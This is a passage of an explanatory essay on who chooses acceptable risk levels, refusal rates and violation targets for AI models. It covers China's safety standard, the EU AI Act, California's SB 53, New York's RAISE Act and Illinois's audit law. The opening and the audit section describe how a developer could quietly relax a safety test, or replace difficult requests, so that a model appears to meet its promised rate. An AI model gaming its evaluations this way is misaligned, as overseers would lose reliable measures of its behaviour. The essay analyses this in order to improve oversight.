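Each change relaxes the requirement while the promised rate stays at 5%, and each could look like routine maintenance of the test, much as lowering a weight looks like tuning. Developers also have good reasons to change their tests, since people keep finding new ways to trick models. A developer could let readers check such changes by running the old and new tests on the same model and publishing both results. Readers would then see the rate fall from 7% to 4% even though the model had not changed.

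### Who chooses in practice

Sometimes the people who choose a target have never seen the product. Haarnoja and colleagues set soft actor-critic's entropy target at minus one per action dimension without giving a reason. A developer who keeps that default when training a robot is still responsible for how the robot behaves, since only the developer can test whether the default suits it.

In other cases, the engineers who train the model choose the target. Ziegler and colleagues set the KL budgets for their style tasks, chose the measure and checked the results themselves. This is reasonable in a research project, where a bad choice mainly means the researchers have to do another run.

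More people help set limits on harm. In Safe RLHF, the researchers chose the thresholds, but the paid workers who labelled answers also helped set the limit, because their labels fixed the zero point of the cost scale. If stricter workers had labelled the same answers, a threshold of zero would have allowed less harm.

A safety team or senior managers may decide how to trade harm against usefulness. For example, when Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, someone had to decide how many blocked requests to accept for each additional attack caught.

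Company policy can constrain the choice of target before anyone trains a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with European rules on who is responsible for risk within a company. The frameworks are dated and most have version numbers, which makes changes easier to notice.

Company frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger precautions. METR, which evaluates AI models, offers developers a template for such frameworks. In one of its examples, a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself poses an unacceptable risk without adequate safeguards. Such a threshold determines when a model needs safeguards but not how often they may fail, which a target for the violation rate would specify.

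Users can choose the target if the product allows it. With the confidence targets that He and colleagues studied, a user could ask for 90% confidence on a medical question and 50% in a quiz. The user would be responsible for choosing a suitable target, and the developer for whether the model could meet it. The models fell far short of their targets on obscure facts, and users could not have corrected this by choosing targets more carefully.

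### A regulator that sets numbers

China has set numerical levels for refusals and harmful answers. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services offered to the public and includes these requirements:

| Measured quantity | Required level |
|---|---|
| Sampled answers free of 31 listed risks | at least 90% |
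| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | at least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | at most 5% |

The standard limits the two kinds of refusal error separately, which avoids the problems of an overall refusal rate. It applies the limits to the finished model, so a company can meet them with penalty weights, multipliers or filters. The 90% figure is in the main text, while the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods for assessment.

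The whole standard is formally a recommendation, but according to the company Tech Jacks Solutions, such standards become mandatory in practice when regulators rely on them. The American researchers who translated the standard think it is unclear how far regulators can enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

The appendix also describes how to build the tests. There must be at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of 17 risks, and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions need updating at least once a month, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. These rules make it harder to pass with an easy test, but they leave gaps:

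- If one risk has only 20 of the 500 questions, it accounts for 4% of the set. A model could answer every question about that risk and still usually pass, provided it refused the rest.
- With 300 questions, a model passes if it fails to refuse 15 or fewer. A model that fails on 7% of such questions in general would still pass about one time in ten.

Service providers can write their own questions within these rules. The standard was based on an earlier technical document with almost the same title, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which required providers to assess their own services and submit the reports when they registered with the authorities. Under that arrangement, the government chooses the level and the categories, but the company influences the measure and does the first check.

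Companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped draft the standard, alongside universities and government bodies. The companies know what models can achieve, but they have an interest in levels that their own models can meet.

The categories matter at least as much as the percentages. The 17 risks include gender discrimination and the promotion of terrorism, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Someone could agree that models should refuse 95% of dangerous requests and still object to what the Chinese government counts as dangerous. Publishing the categories at least lets people see what they disagree about.

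### What European and American law leaves to developers

European and American lawmakers have taken a different approach. The main rules discussed here require developers to manage risk and in some cases to publish their methods, but none sets a maximum violation rate, refusal rate or probability of catastrophe:

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who proposes the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
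| EU AI Act, Article 9, on high-risk systems | starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | the provider |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | voluntary, but enforcement of the underlying duties began in August 2026 | the developer |
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | starts on 1 January 2027 | the developer |
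| Illinois's SB 315 | starts on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | the developer |

The EU dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the delays that the EU adopted in July 2026.

The EU AI Act's rule on risk management, set out in the European Commission's *Article 9*, covers high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or lenders assess credit. It requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable". The rule doesn't specify who judges this, but the provider runs the risk management system and so has to make the first judgment.

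Article 9 also requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This comes close to requiring a target. The provider must choose the measure and the level before testing, which makes it harder to adjust either to fit the results. But a provider could choose an easy threshold, and the article contains no figure to compare it with.

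The same article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development, even once the risk is acceptable. A provider who relied on a multiplier alone might therefore meet the threshold and still neglect this duty.

**General-purpose models in the EU.** A separate set of duties applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code offers developers a way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code have to:

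1. define measurable levels of risk, based on what a model can do, and justify how they will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable;
2. allow a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that might fail;
3. go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable;
4. record how and why they change their framework, with a version number and a date.

The think tank CSET considers it critical that developers set these risk levels in advance. Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, but setting the levels early keeps them from quietly changing them just before a release. The code lets developers update the framework, so this protection depends on other people noticing the update and objecting. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, receives the full framework within five business days of its confirmation, but the public sees only what the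 developer publishes.

The code also lets a developer estimate the risk with a score such as "moderate" instead of a range of probabilities. Two developers could both call a risk moderate while one thinks it ten times as likely as the other.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how they define their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore requires the kind of visible change that Ramirez and colleagues discuss. However, the developer doesn't need anyone's approval, and it may remove information to protect trade secrets or public safety if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

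The numbers in the law determine whom it covers and which harms it concerns. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A limit on risk would also need a probability, but the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

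SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This makes a precise promise more valuable to the public and riskier for the company. If a developer promises a violation rate of at most 1% and reaches 2%, anyone with the test results can see the failure. It is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Without a rule on how precise a framework must be, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to avoid numbers.

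*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the first version of New York's law, prohibited companies from deploying models that posed risks of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the amended law is closer to California's, and both require developers to publish frameworks that explain their approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk.

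Illinois is the first state to require an outside check. Its law requires companies with revenue above $500 million to pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

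The audit separates the people who choose the level from those who check it. But an auditor who finds that a company followed its own framework has not shown that the framework was strict enough. In the earlier example, an auditor might confirm that the measured violation rate was 4%, below the promised limit of 5%. The auditor could still miss that the developer had replaced most of the difficult test requests, unless the audit also covered how the requests were chosen.

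### Should governments set the level?

A public threshold would give people outside the company a say in how much risk they face. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a few decisions by AI companies could produce much of the risk to public safety. At that time, companies used capability thresholds and did not seem to use risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability thresholds are still the usual practice, whereas established standards in other fields normally rest on explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable. It cites proposals to involve the public, for example through panels that represent different groups.

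Competition is another reason to hold every company to the same limit. In the earlier example where avoiding harm had come to sacrifice less usefulness, tightening the limit from 10 to 5 reduced usefulness by 90 points. A company that did this alone might lose customers to a less careful rival. If every company had to meet a limit of 5, none would gain an advantage by staying at 10.

A common level would also help with the problem of baselines. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the riskiest model already available, the acceptable level can rise without anyone changing the rule. For example, if each new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the permitted risk after ten releases is 2.6 times the original, whereas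 an absolute limit would stay the same.

The main objection is that nobody can yet measure the most serious risks well enough to tell whether a model meets its target. Suppose the law limited the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year. One team of experts might estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. The model would break the limit by the first estimate and meet it by the second, so the decision would depend on which team the company hires, even though the precise limit makes it look more objective.

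Testing can't easily settle such disagreements. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. This is practical for answers to harmful questions but not for real attacks, and attackers who learn from their failures don't make independent attempts.

Calling a risk "moderate" leaves the uncertainty in place, though, and hides the disagreement between the two teams, which readers could see if both estimates were published. A regulator could require developers to publish a range and the reasoning behind it without making a model's release depend on a single figure.

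*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes between using risk thresholds directly to make decisions and using them indirectly. In an indirect approach, a developer could start with a tolerable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level without safeguards, and test the model for them. The developer would still have to defend its estimate of how a capability leads to harm. But others could dispute that estimate separately from the test results, and the developer could revise it when better evidence appeared.

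The case for public numbers is stronger for common failures, such as forbidden answers to harmful questions and needless refusals of harmless ones, because evaluators can count these in large samples and repeat the test on different models. China's standard shows that a government can set such limits, but that the same number can allow very different behaviour depending on who writes the questions. A regulator that wanted comparable results would need an independent body to write shared questions, keep some secret so that companies couldn't train on them, and report results for each category of harm as well as the average.
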